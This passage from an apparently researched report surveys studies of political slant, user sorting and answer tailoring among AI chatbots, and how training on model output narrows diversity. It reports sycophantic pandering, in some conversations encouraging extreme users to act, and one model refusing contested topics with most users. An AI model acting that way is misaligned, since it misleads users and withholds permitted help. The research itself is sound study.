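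Williams accepts that experts are sometimes wrong, and that losing diverse opinion could be dangerous when they are. Chatbots can also misreport what experts know. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a Forum AI test, nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained at least one factual error.

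If Grok and Claude describe a video the same way, their agreement may seem like independent confirmation from opposite camps, but their similar training could have led both to the same mistake.

### When the experts disagree

It is hardest to base an account of an issue on expert opinion where the experts disagree. Gürdal and Torul studied this in *Silicon Experts* (2026), using votes from the Kent Clark Center's panels of economists, which were also the source of Kaplan and Kashyap's comments on rent caps. They gave 15 models from five providers 885 propositions that the economists had voted on between 2011 and 2026. Each model chose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", gave a short reason and rated its confidence from 1 to 10.

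The models chose the economists' most common answer between 45.2% of the time (Grok 4.1) and 64.6% of the time (Gemini 3.0 Flash). Every model except Grok 4.1 came within one step of that answer at least 85% of the time. Thirteen of the 15 models chose it more often than the average economist on the panel, who did so 52.4% of the time. This supports Matthews and Williams, at least for questions that economists have largely settled.

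The models matched the panel less well when the economists' votes were more spread out. Gürdal and Torul present this as a failure of the models, but some of the mismatch is hard to avoid. If 40% of the economists agree and the rest are split among the other answers, a model that chooses "uncertain" misses the most common answer but isn't necessarily wrong.

The models' confidence is more worrying, because a reader could easily think a question was settled when economists were split. Economists chose "uncertain" 21.0% of the time and gave no opinion 17.9% of the time, while the models chose "uncertain" 12.5% of the time. The models chose "agree" 59.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the economists. Their average confidence was 7.5 out of 10, compared with the economists' 5.8, and in some of the most disputed areas it stayed high while their accuracy fell. Across all the propositions,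 though, most of the models had confidence ratings that matched their accuracy better than the economists' did.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "uncertain" to 32.9% of the propositions, while Grok 4.1 did so for only 0.7%. If a tenant asks Claude about a disputed effect of rent caps and a landlord asks Grok, the tenant may well be told the effect is uncertain while the landlord may get a definite answer, although both models learned from the same economic debate.

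Of the 15 models, 13 also sided more readily with market-oriented economists than with those who favour government intervention. This fits poorly with the usual finding that models lean left, and suggests that a model's lean depends on which questions researchers ask.

### A shared lean and different habits

Most of the studies that find a left-leaning slant cover American politics. Andrew Hall and his colleagues surveyed Americans and collected about 180,000 comparisons between models' answers. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all of the 24 models as leaning left. One widely used model seemed to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics. When the researchers instructed models to be more neutral, people saw less slant and were more interested in using them. The survey measured perceived slant, which depends partly on readers' own politics, but perceived slant may affect who chooses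 which chatbot more than any objective measure of slant.

In 2026, Schaul asked newer models the questions from the same survey and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then checked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results for each model.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
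|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

The models at the top and bottom of the table differ widely, but they don't take opposite sides. Gemini gave both sides' arguments in 93% of its answers and never gave only the right's. It was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory. So a ChatGPT user who also asks Gemini would hear the conservative case alongside the liberal one, but ChatGPT would add little for a Gemini user.

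The providers disputed the results. OpenAI couldn't replicate them, Google couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers from Gemini, and Anthropic pointed out that Claude normally has more room for context. Thirty words is very little space for a political argument, although Gemini's answers usually included both sides.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used a much less direct method. It put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over forming a union at work, and increased the pressure to take a stand over four stages. Three other models scored the values in each reply, and the study combined these scores into a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven of the eight models averaged between 25 and 39, and Grok averaged −8. But a deliberately balanced test answer scored 15.5, not zero. Relative to that answer, the seven were only 9 to 23 points to the left,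 and Grok was about 23 points to the right.

A model's usual answer also differs from the range of answers it can give. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) borrowed the idea of the Overton window, the range of opinions a society considers acceptable at a given time. They had 27 models write essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a quiz with one economic and one social scale. Each model wrote without a role and then in eight extreme roles, such as an authoritarian left-winger. Another model rated the essays, and the researchers calculated how much of the quiz's political map each model covered.

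Models' answers covered from less than 1% of the map to 67%, the figure for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models' ordinary answers tended to be further left and more socially liberal than those of older models, but newer models also covered more of the map when given a role to play. A single model can now offer more diverse points of view than before, but mainly to people who ask for them.

Most of the models produced few convincing essays in the authoritarian roles, or in a role that combined free-market economics with social liberalism, a common starting point for opposing rent caps. A user who switched between models would often have met the same gaps. It is unclear whether the models avoided these positions or were just poor at imitating them.

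### What different tests find about Grok

Grok is the mainstream model most likely to differ from the others, but researchers disagree about how far it does.

| Test | Result for Grok |
|---|---|
| Political Compass quiz (Brookings) | Clearly further right than in earlier tests |
| Pew Research Center quiz (Brookings) | On the left, as an "establishment liberal" |
| Role-play (Khetan and Khetan) | Slightly right on average, but not significantly |
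| Short answers (Schaul) | The most right-leaning answers of any model, but more left-leaning ones |
| Questions on world politics (*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*) | On the same side as most models on 22 of 24 issues |

Part of the explanation is that these tests used different versions of Grok, which xAI has changed repeatedly. In July 2025, Grok named misinformation the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and Brookings reports that the version released the next day named low birth rates instead. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) describes a New York Times test of the updates up to July 11. More than half of Grok's answers had moved right, especially on government and the economy, but about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues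 such as abortion and discrimination.

Grok's political leanings also seem to vary by subject. In the role-play test, its scores varied more between scenarios than any other model's, with a standard deviation of 31 points on the 200-point scale, compared with 8 for GPT. Its average near the middle seems to come from firm answers in both directions rather than from balanced ones. The Decoder notes that Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, in line with Musk's public position, while leaning left on many other topics. It suspects that someone at xAI intervened on that subject. Someone who chose Grok for its politics would get conservative answers to some questions and conventional answers to others, without knowing in advance which to expect.

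### Chatbots with a declared side

Chatbots advertised as conservative might add more variety. Brookings tested two, Gab's Arya and Truth Search, which belongs to Donald Trump's social network Truth Social. Arya was the most conservative of the seven chatbots tested on both quizzes, and it rated Democrats at 20 out of 100 and Republicans at 70. But when the researchers asked each question three times, Arya's answers varied on 42.5% of the questions, and it often garbled the wording of the options.

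This result is hard to reconcile with Schaul's, in which Arya gave left-leaning arguments far more often than right-leaning ones. The tests took place months apart, so Gab may have changed the model. The tasks also differed, since Brookings made Arya choose from a list of options and Schaul asked it to write. Further training on political statements could easily teach a model to pick the conservative option without giving it many conservative arguments, which would fit the evidence that models acquire most of their range in pre-training. But nobody has tested this explanation on Arya.

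Variety disappears in a simpler way with Truth Search, which runs on Perplexity. The main sign of adaptation that Brookings found was in its sources. It repeatedly cited a handful of conservative outlets, even when their articles had little to do with the question, yet its answers placed it on the left in both quizzes. People who chose Truth Search to get away from mainstream AI were therefore still getting answers from a mainstream system, but with different citations.

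### Chinese models

Chinese models differ sharply from the others on a few subjects and very little elsewhere. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* compared nine models on 24 issues, most of them international. Only DeepSeek's answers matched the Chinese government's position on minority rights, human rights in Xinjiang and the territorial disputes in the South China Sea. DeepSeek and two other models supported China's rule over Tibet, and DeepSeek and one other model supported its building of artificial islands.

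On American domestic politics, however, DeepSeek's answers were close to those of OpenAI's model in Schaul's test, and both models gave arguments against the death penalty. In the role-play scenarios, DeepSeek scored 37 and the two models from the Chinese company Alibaba scored about 26, all within the range of the American models other than Grok. Censorship or deliberate training could explain why the differences are confined to subjects that matter to the Chinese government, but the study of the nine models didn't examine what caused the differences.

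In its results, all nine models took the same side on 11 of the 24 issues when asked directly, and a single model differed from the rest on seven more. As a rough measure of diversity, the formula for the effective number of equally common items, applied to each issue, gives an average of 1.23 positions, where 1 means complete agreement and 2 an even split. Four of the nine models came from OpenAI, which may make agreement look more common than it is among providers. But the issue that divided the models most evenly, whether demands for democracy set off the Arab Spring, also divided OpenAI's models two against two.

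### How much political diversity there is

Today's models give similar answers about well-documented facts. Nine or more of them may provide only as much independent information as two or three separate sources, and a user gains more from a better model than from one made by a different company. Models differ much more on recent and disputed claims, but some of these differences come from search results and product settings and may change from week to week.

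On domestic policy, most models lean moderately left, at least when researchers ask about American politics. They differ more in whether they include opposing arguments and in how sure they sound. Grok offers a real alternative to this lean on some subjects, but the chatbots that advertise an alternative have so far not provided one reliably. Models disagree most strongly on questions where a government or an owner has a clear interest, such as Xinjiang for DeepSeek and transgender rights for Grok. This disagreement is probably the least useful kind, since it may reflect that interest more than independent thought about the question.

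Voting advice may be an exception, because even small differences in emphasis can change which party a chatbot recommends. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen reported in April 2026 that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini tend to favour certain Danish parties when people ask whom to vote for.

The studies of economists and of political slant suggest different answers on rent caps. A chatbot might use market-oriented economics to predict what a cap would do and still give more weight to tenants when it recommends a policy. If most chatbots did both, the tenant and the landlord would each like part of the answer and dislike part of it, whichever chatbot they asked.

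## Which people use which models, and how answers are tailored to them

Most chatbot users regularly see answers from only one chatbot. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a brief from a firm that tracks mobile apps, reports that 86% of American users used one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026, 11% used two, and 3% used three or more. The brief counted an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month.

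Looser definitions of using several chatbots give higher figures. In February, Fortune (2026) cited Apptopia data in which one in five AI users had several apps. That count covers only phones, so someone with ChatGPT on her phone and Copilot on her office computer would be counted as using only one. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) gives the share of US adults who ever use each chatbot, including 44% for ChatGPT, 24% for Gemini, 17% for Microsoft's Copilot and 14% for Meta AI. With the smaller brands, the shares add up to 116%. Only about half of adults use any chatbot, so the average user uses more than two.

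These figures are consistent if people have one main chatbot and use others for particular jobs. PYMNTS's *The Battle for AI Isn’t About Models. It’s About Habits* describes this pattern and compares it to buying most things from Amazon but wine from a specialist. ChatGPT was the main chatbot in every group of users. If the tenant uses her second chatbot only to make pictures, she doesn't get another opinion on rent caps from it.

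People who try a second chatbot don't necessarily use the first one less. Apptopia studied four kinds of switch among ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, comparing how long people used each app in the 30 days before and after they downloaded the new one. In three of the four cases, people kept using the new app but spent more time in the old one than before. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude. Their time in ChatGPT fell by 13.5%. These results don't prove that trying a second chatbot makes people use the first one more, because people may download another when they have more work for chatbots in general.

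Loyalty seems weaker over a longer period, at least among the few who pay. In *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, Lisa (2026) reports from card data on 174 million consumers that the biggest providers keep fewer than half their subscribers for a year. Some of those who cancel probably keep using the free version. Those who switch chatbots see the old and new chatbots' answers months apart, so it is hard for them to notice where the answers disagree.

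This leaves people little chance to encounter differing views from different chatbots. According to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, estimates of how many US adults have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on the question. If 14% of these people regularly use more than one chatbot, as in Apptopia's figures, only about 1% to 6% of adults could easily have compared two chatbots' answers about the election, and presumably fewer did. The share may be higher if people who ask about politics use chatbots more than most users do.

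The web-traffic firm Similarweb estimates that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google, according to *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026). But Google now puts AI summaries at the top of many results, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that six in ten US adults say they read such summaries. So some people who use Google as a second source are reading the output of another language model.

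### How concentrated the market is

ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Tech Digest puts market shares at the end of that month at 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, with every other chatbot below 5%. The formula for market shares gives an effective number of about 3.2 chatbots, which means two users picked at random would have roughly a 30% chance of using the same one.

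The market has become less concentrated. ChatGPT's share of daily users in the United States fell from 57% to 42% in six months, while Gemini's rose from 13% to 25%, according to Apptopia figures in EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. In June, ChatGPT's share rose for the first time in eleven months, although its number of daily users fell.

A market can have an effective number of three chatbots even if most people use only one. In the rent example, most people would then not consult both chatbots. Either tenants and landlords would be spread across the chatbots more or less at random, or each group would mostly use its own.

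### Politics and the choice of a chatbot

Politics has little to do with whether people use AI at work. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) used a Gallup survey of workers and found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in their jobs in early 2026. Democrats also used it for a wider range of tasks. But the gap in frequent use was no longer statistically significant after controlling for education, and it reversed after also controlling for occupation and industry, because Democrats more often have the kinds of jobs in which people use AI.

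Age makes a far bigger difference. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Half of the population uses no chatbot, and about seven in ten of these people said they were unlikely to start within a year.

This evidence doesn't settle whether politics affects which chatbot people choose, especially at home, where no employer picks the software, but there are some reasons to expect that it does. In the same survey, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. Two years earlier, the parties hadn't differed meaningfully. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) notes that political elites increasingly portray AI models as taking sides, and Republicans are more likely than Democrats to see ChatGPT as biased against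 their party.

The best direct evidence comes from *Political Identity Drives Choice of Large Language Models* (2026), an experiment by Michael Heseltine, Christopher Bail and colleagues. In it, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose which system to use. The experiment varied whether participants saw brand names or neutral labels and, separately, whether they saw political or general-knowledge answers first. Participants then earned money for accurate answers, which gave them a reason to ignore politics and pick the best system.

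*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and 19.9 points in a later task that paid participants for accuracy. Pay evidently didn't remove the effect of politics, but it may not have caused the increase either, because by then participants had also seen more of the systems' answers. Some probably believed that the system they found congenial was the more accurate one.

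71% of participants also returned to a system they had previously preferred, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen among the four at random. Törnberg and colleagues' estimates imply a rate of about 77% when participants saw brand names and 65% when they didn't, so seeing a familiar name seems to make people somewhat more likely to return. The researchers warn against treating all of this as habit, since people also return to a system because they think it is better.

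A gap of 19.9 points is real sorting, but far from complete. If there were only two chatbots, one congenial to each party, a gap of that size would mean that about 60% of people chose the one that suited their party and 40% chose the other, which is a fifth of the way from random choice to complete sorting.

Sorting may be weaker in the market than in the experiment. Participants had four systems side by side, whereas most people start with whichever chatbot they have heard of or already have on their phone. Only 8% of US adults use Grok and 6% use Claude, the two systems that divided the parties. According to Apptopia, Grok's daily users in the United States fell by 28.2% between April and the end of June 2026, although those who stayed used it more often. Sorting may be stronger where a chatbot is built into a site people already use, as on X, where the users who ask Grok to check posts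 are mostly Republican.

People who choose a chatbot for its politics may not get the politics they expect. In a study by Andrew Hall and his colleagues, which Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, Americans rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. A Republican who picked Grok because of Elon Musk might have heard more left-leaning arguments than before. Grok's answers may now be closer to its reputation, because Timoneda found that Grok 4.3 leans significantly further right than Grok 3.

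### How one model gives many slants

People can get different answers from the same chatbot. A chatbot can get information about a user from the conversation, any standing instructions the user has written, and a memory that carries details from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT's memory draws on past conversations even when the user never asked it to remember anything. Even with memory turned off, the model often has access to the user's full name and general location.

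To study tailored answers, Lazovich prompted ChatGPT-3.5 with users' political affiliations in *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*. A more recent study, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025), shows that ChatGPT can store a user's political views even if the user never names a party. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu opened new accounts for two invented people, one with typically Republican views on abortion, guns, diversity programmes and vaccines, and one with typically Democratic views. Repeating a view up to ten times left nothing in the account's memory. Discussing the reasons for the view worked better. The abortion view took eight messages to store, but after that the account saved the Democrat's views on diversity programmes and gun control straight away.

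Karadal and Keküllüoğlu then asked eight questions on other subjects. Answers to the Republican accounts mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the Democratic accounts mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. A landlord who has talked to ChatGPT about gun rights might therefore read about rent caps mainly in economic terms, even if he never mentioned his politics. Some of the differences could be chance, because there were so few accounts and questions.

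*AI Pandering* (2026) tested longer conversations. Language models played personas with various political views, who talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbot moved towards the persona's initial view. Both chatbots recommended different news sources to left-wing and right-wing personas and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect appeared quickly and was greatest with extreme personas, whom the chatbots sometimes encouraged to act on their views.

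Tailoring how certain a chatbot sounds is a particular problem for the hope that chatbots can give people a shared picture of reality. Two users can read the same fact but end up with different levels of confidence in it, and a test that checks only whether the fact appears would not detect the difference. However, simulated partisans probably push political conversations harder than most real people do, so tests that use them may overstate how much tailoring real users see.

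In the largest comparison of models, researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil tested 21 models on Brazilian political issues. They asked each model for answers without information about the user, then for a left-wing user and for a right-wing one (La Banca, 2026, *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization*). Every model shifted its answers towards the user's politics. On the researchers' "chameleon index", which measures the size of this shift, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, while Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano scored highest. Model size alone didn't explain the differences.

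Answers to left-wing and right-wing users differed more on public safety and the economy than on corruption, justice and democratic institutions. Rent caps are an economic question, so answers about them may well be strongly tailored. La Banca reports that the tailored answers weren't factually incorrect but left out facts and opinions that conflicted with the user's view.

A user's political identity seems to influence a model's answers more than other personal details do. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave ten models various details about the user, and stated ideology shifted the answers more than any other personal characteristic in every model it analysed. Politically loaded terms and assumptions built into the question also affected the answers. A tenant who asks how to stop landlords from exploiting people and a landlord who asks how to stop the city from destroying the housing market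 both reveal a good deal about their views through the question alone.

Providers also differ in how they tailor answers. Timoneda tested six deployed systems and found that Claude refused to discuss contested issues with most users, and engaged more with conservatives but didn't adopt their position. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave centrist answers to liberals. Its newer version no longer accommodated liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives, whereas OpenAI's GPT mirrored both groups. A conservative who asks GPT and Grok about abortion may therefore find that both agree, while a liberal gets some disagreement from Grok. All the systems mostly gave all users the same answer on climate change and Nazism, although Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics.

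### Tailoring in real accounts

Tests with simulated users can show what a model is able to do, but not how much an ordinary person's history changes its answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project measured this in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races and had them install a browser extension that asked ChatGPT the same kinds of election questions from their own accounts. The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off, and the repeats showed how much answers varied by chance.

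Two models from different companies rated every answer on a scale from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). They were not told which answers had used memory. On average, memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasized, and their tone and sources did not differ substantially.

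Some answers changed much more. One Michigan Democrat, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 with memory off and one rated −3 with memory on that recommended the Democratic candidate. But this example could be partly chance, and the average is a better guide to what most users see.

The average is tiny compared with the shifts in the simulated tests. One likely reason is that real accounts contain recipes, work emails and homework, with perhaps only an occasional hint about politics. Another is that participants asked questions the researchers had written, so their wording couldn't reveal their politics. The comparison also misses any tailoring to a user's name or location, because these could affect the answers even with memory off. The study measures how memory affects the answer to a single neutral question, and tailoring could be considerably stronger over a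 long argument. The results are preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change.

### One provider is not one viewpoint

The rent example can show how tailoring compares with sorting. As before, landlords start at −0.4 and tenants at +0.4, and everyone moves 30% of the way towards the answer they read. The memory study used a scale from −3 to +3, so dividing its results by 3 puts them on the example's scale from −1 to +1. The study's average shift then becomes about 0.03 in each direction.

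| What people read | Gap between camps afterwards |
|---|---|
| One chatbot, same answer for everyone | 0.56 |
| One chatbot, tailored as much as in the memory study | 0.58 |
| Two chatbots at −0.3 and +0.3, sorting of 10.3 points | 0.58 |
| Two chatbots at −0.3 and +0.3, sorting of 19.9 points | 0.60 |
| One chatbot, answers halfway to each camp's average | 0.68 |
| Two chatbots at −0.3 and +0.3, complete sorting | 0.74 |
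| One chatbot, answers at each camp's average | 0.80 |

The positions of the two chatbots are invented, so the exact order means little. Still, tailoring of the kind researchers have measured in real accounts preserves only a little of the original division, and so does sorting of the kind they have measured in an experiment. A single chatbot that fully mirrored its users would preserve more of the division than two rival chatbots with completely separate audiences, because it could match each camp more closely than a product made for a large audience can.

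So the number of providers is a poor measure of how many viewpoints reach the public. Even ten companies wouldn't help the landlord if all their chatbots mirrored his views, and he might reasonably take their agreement as ten confirmations. Tailoring can also remove a protection that monoculture offers. People who all read the same answer can argue about it with each other, but a tailored answer appears in a private conversation.

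Tailoring might also reduce sorting, since people have less reason to leave a chatbot that already suits them. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on a balanced mixture of Democratic and Republican preferences, labeled with each user's party. After training, a model from the Mistral family gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on roughly 19% to 24% of new questions, but one from the Qwen family did so on only 3% to 4%. They trained each model just once, so this is weak evidence about the families. Still, the results suggest that a provider with customers in both parties could give each party different answers instead of losing one party's customers.

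### What this means for tests of political lean

Most tests that find a left-leaning slant give the model no information about the user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked whether such tests measure the model's own position or its guess about who is asking. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, to three sets of political questions. They varied only a short introduction about the person asking.

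When the person asking gave no introduction, all six models leaned left. On the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70% to 77% of the time. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, so every model's answers were then closer to Republicans' on most questions. It rose only to between 85% and 93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat. On the study's main measure, which compares the whole pattern of answers with each party's, the conservative introduction shifted the models' answers eight times as far as the progressive one.

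Törnberg and Schimmel suggest an explanation for this imbalance. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. They also asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. When the asker gave no introduction, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a declared progressive and 19% for a declared conservative. The models' usual left lean may therefore be partly sycophancy towards an imagined academic, which would leave them little room to move further left when a progressive asks.

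The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the very strong evidence that answers depend on the asker. As Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge, the reasons models give for their answers can differ from what produces those answers. Introducing the asker as a university researcher hardly changed the results. This would happen if the models had already assumed the asker was an academic, but also if they had a fixed lean that the introduction did not shift.

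They also point out that the models with the strongest left lean moved furthest right for a conservative, with a correlation of 0.80. But if all six models ended up in about the same place, those that began further left would have moved further, whatever the reason for their starting position. The introduction, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," is also ambiguous. A model could read it as a request to answer as a conservative, which would make the shift look more like sycophancy than it was.

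Some findings suggest that a left lean remains when the user is unknown. In the Brazilian study, all but one of the 21 models (Grok 4.1) were left of the midpoint when they had no information about the user. In Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's test, ChatGPT's answers to an account with no stated views most resembled its answers to one of the Democratic versions. Törnberg and Schimmel also accept that the lean is real under the usual test conditions, but they dispute that it shows how the same model will answer a conservative.

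Test results may also differ from what users see because many researchers reach the model through an API, a connection for software developers that bypasses some of the public chatbot's instructions and features. The research studio Convovo used an API to ask two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms, and required a single name for each. *Grok Chooses Republicans, and OpenAI Chooses Democrats* (Syzov, 2026, in Ukrainian) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. This is one of the largest political differences anyone has found between two leading models, but the public ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the question.

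OpenAI objected that the test therefore didn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, replied that simple prompts also got the apps to make recommendations, which largely matched the earlier results. He also argued that the same leanings could affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election. Both findings can be true, because a model can show a strong preference when forced to choose while the product built on it keeps most of that preference out of ordinary conversations.

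Tests run without a real user represent some people's experience better than others'. In real accounts, memory changed the slant of ChatGPT's answers only slightly, so a test of the public chatbot with memory off may be a fair approximation for someone who asks a plainly worded question and rarely discusses politics. It would be a poor guide to what the landlord reads if he starts by saying that he is a conservative and that the city is trying to ruin him.

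## How training feedback draws models together or apart

Providers retrain their models regularly, and what people do with today's models affects what the next ones learn. This can happen through two loops, with opposite results. In the text loop, people publish text that models wrote, and providers collect it from the web to train new models. If every provider trains on the same mixture, their models may become narrower and more alike. In the audience loop, users show which answers they prefer, and a provider can train its next model to give more answers of that kind. If tenants mostly use one chatbot and landlords another, the two chatbots may drift apart.

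### Models that learn from each other's text

*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) argues that future models will probably train on each other's outputs, because providers use text from the web and people increasingly use models to write it. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a check of 900,000 English web pages that a crawler first found in April 2025. A detector flagged 74.2% of them as containing some AI-written text, though it may have been only a small part of many pages.

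A model that trains repeatedly on its own output tends to lose whatever is rare, a process called model collapse. Suppose one in a thousand texts about rent caps mentions that the caps can help children stay at the same school. A random sample of 1,000 texts leaves this argument out 37% of the time, and a model that learns only from that sample can't get it back. Something similar can happen when a provider deliberately trains a new model on another model's text. Fortier and colleagues cite several studies in which the new model inherited the old one's lack of variety and made it worse.

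Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, asked whether having several models slows the collapse. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its own part and then wrote continuations of passages from that part. Hodel and West shuffled everything the copies had written, divided it equally again and retrained each copy on its new share. They ran ten rounds, and only the first used human text.

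They scored the models by their perplexity on other Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower perplexity means better predictions. If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

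A single model did best at first, because it had all the human text to learn from, but it soon got worse. Sixteen models started badly, since each saw only a sixteenth of the text, and then improved. The number of models that performed best on average rose from one over the first two or three rounds to four over all ten, and kept rising when Hodel and West continued to 20 rounds. With a model nearly three times as large, the best number was already 16 after ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the model-written text with human text in every round helped the single model most, but hardly changed the best number.

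Their explanation is that a model gains little from text that resembles what it already writes, whereas another model's text may contain something it has lost. They think part of the benefit also comes from splitting the data, because each model then trains on less of the degraded text. But differences between the models seem to matter too, since two models from different families did better than two from the same family, even when all of them started with the same training text.

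Hodel and West's experiment is only weak evidence about chatbots and beliefs. Its largest models had about 355 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in leading models. They created diversity by splitting one collection of text at random, while real providers train on largely overlapping text and differ in other ways. And perplexity measures only how well a model predicts Wikipedia text, so sixteen models could all score well and still give everyone the same advice about rent caps.

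Liu and Han retrained eight somewhat larger models for five rounds. In each round, every model started again from its original state and trained on the whole pool of text. The models drifted in the same direction, and common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand. When one model, Phi-2, wrote 90% of the pool, the others didn't end up any closer to it. It mainly slowed the drift, leaving the group about two and a half rounds behind. Human text also slowed the drift.

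The models lost common words because of settings that discourage repetition. Without those settings, they used more common words each round and began to repeat themselves. So the setup the models shared affected how their writing changed more than which model wrote most of the text. Whether they also became more alike depended on the embedding model used to measure them. With one, the spread among them fell by about four fifths, and with another it stayed about the same. Liu and Han suspect that a dominant model would draw the others toward it only if its influence could build up from round to round, which restarting prevented.

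How far the text loop pulls models together also depends on how much human text each provider has to itself. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, derived a limit for the long run. In the simplest case,

variance between models ≤ variance between their human data / (1 + mk)²

Here m is the amount of model-written text for each unit of human text, and k measures how strongly the models are connected by learning from each other. Suppose the two chatbots in the rent example got their positions of −0.3 and +0.3 from their own human data. Each now also trains on an equal amount of model-written text, half from itself and half from its rival, so m and k are both 1. The chatbots end up at −0.15 and +0.15. With three times as much model-written text as human text, they end up at −0.075 and +0.075. They don't fully converge, because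 each keeps its own human data. If both had started with the same human data, they would have held the same position from the start.

Wei and colleagues tested four image generators and found that more synthetic training images and denser connections between the models generally made them more alike. Models that learned only from their own images stayed different, but mostly because they had become unstable.

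The narrowing can happen without retraining, since chatbots can search the web before they answer. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found in simulations that a model's answers collapse when the pages it retrieves are ones it wrote itself. People can add to the problem without publishing any AI-written text. Someone might ask ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then write their own article about them. A detector of AI text wouldn't flag the article, even though the model chose the films.

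### What happens when people are part of the loop

Unlike models, people can notice that something is missing and look for it elsewhere. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates 25 people who can do this. It represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. In each round, a person can pay full price for a random draw from the whole curve, pay less for an AI draw from the middle, or learn nothing. The latest 100 draws form the public's estimate of the curve. People earn more if their draw improves that estimate, so rare knowledge becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer.

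Peterson measured how far the public picture was from the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.09 when AI draws cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper (2.3 times as far, by Peterson's calculation), and 0.40 when they were half price.

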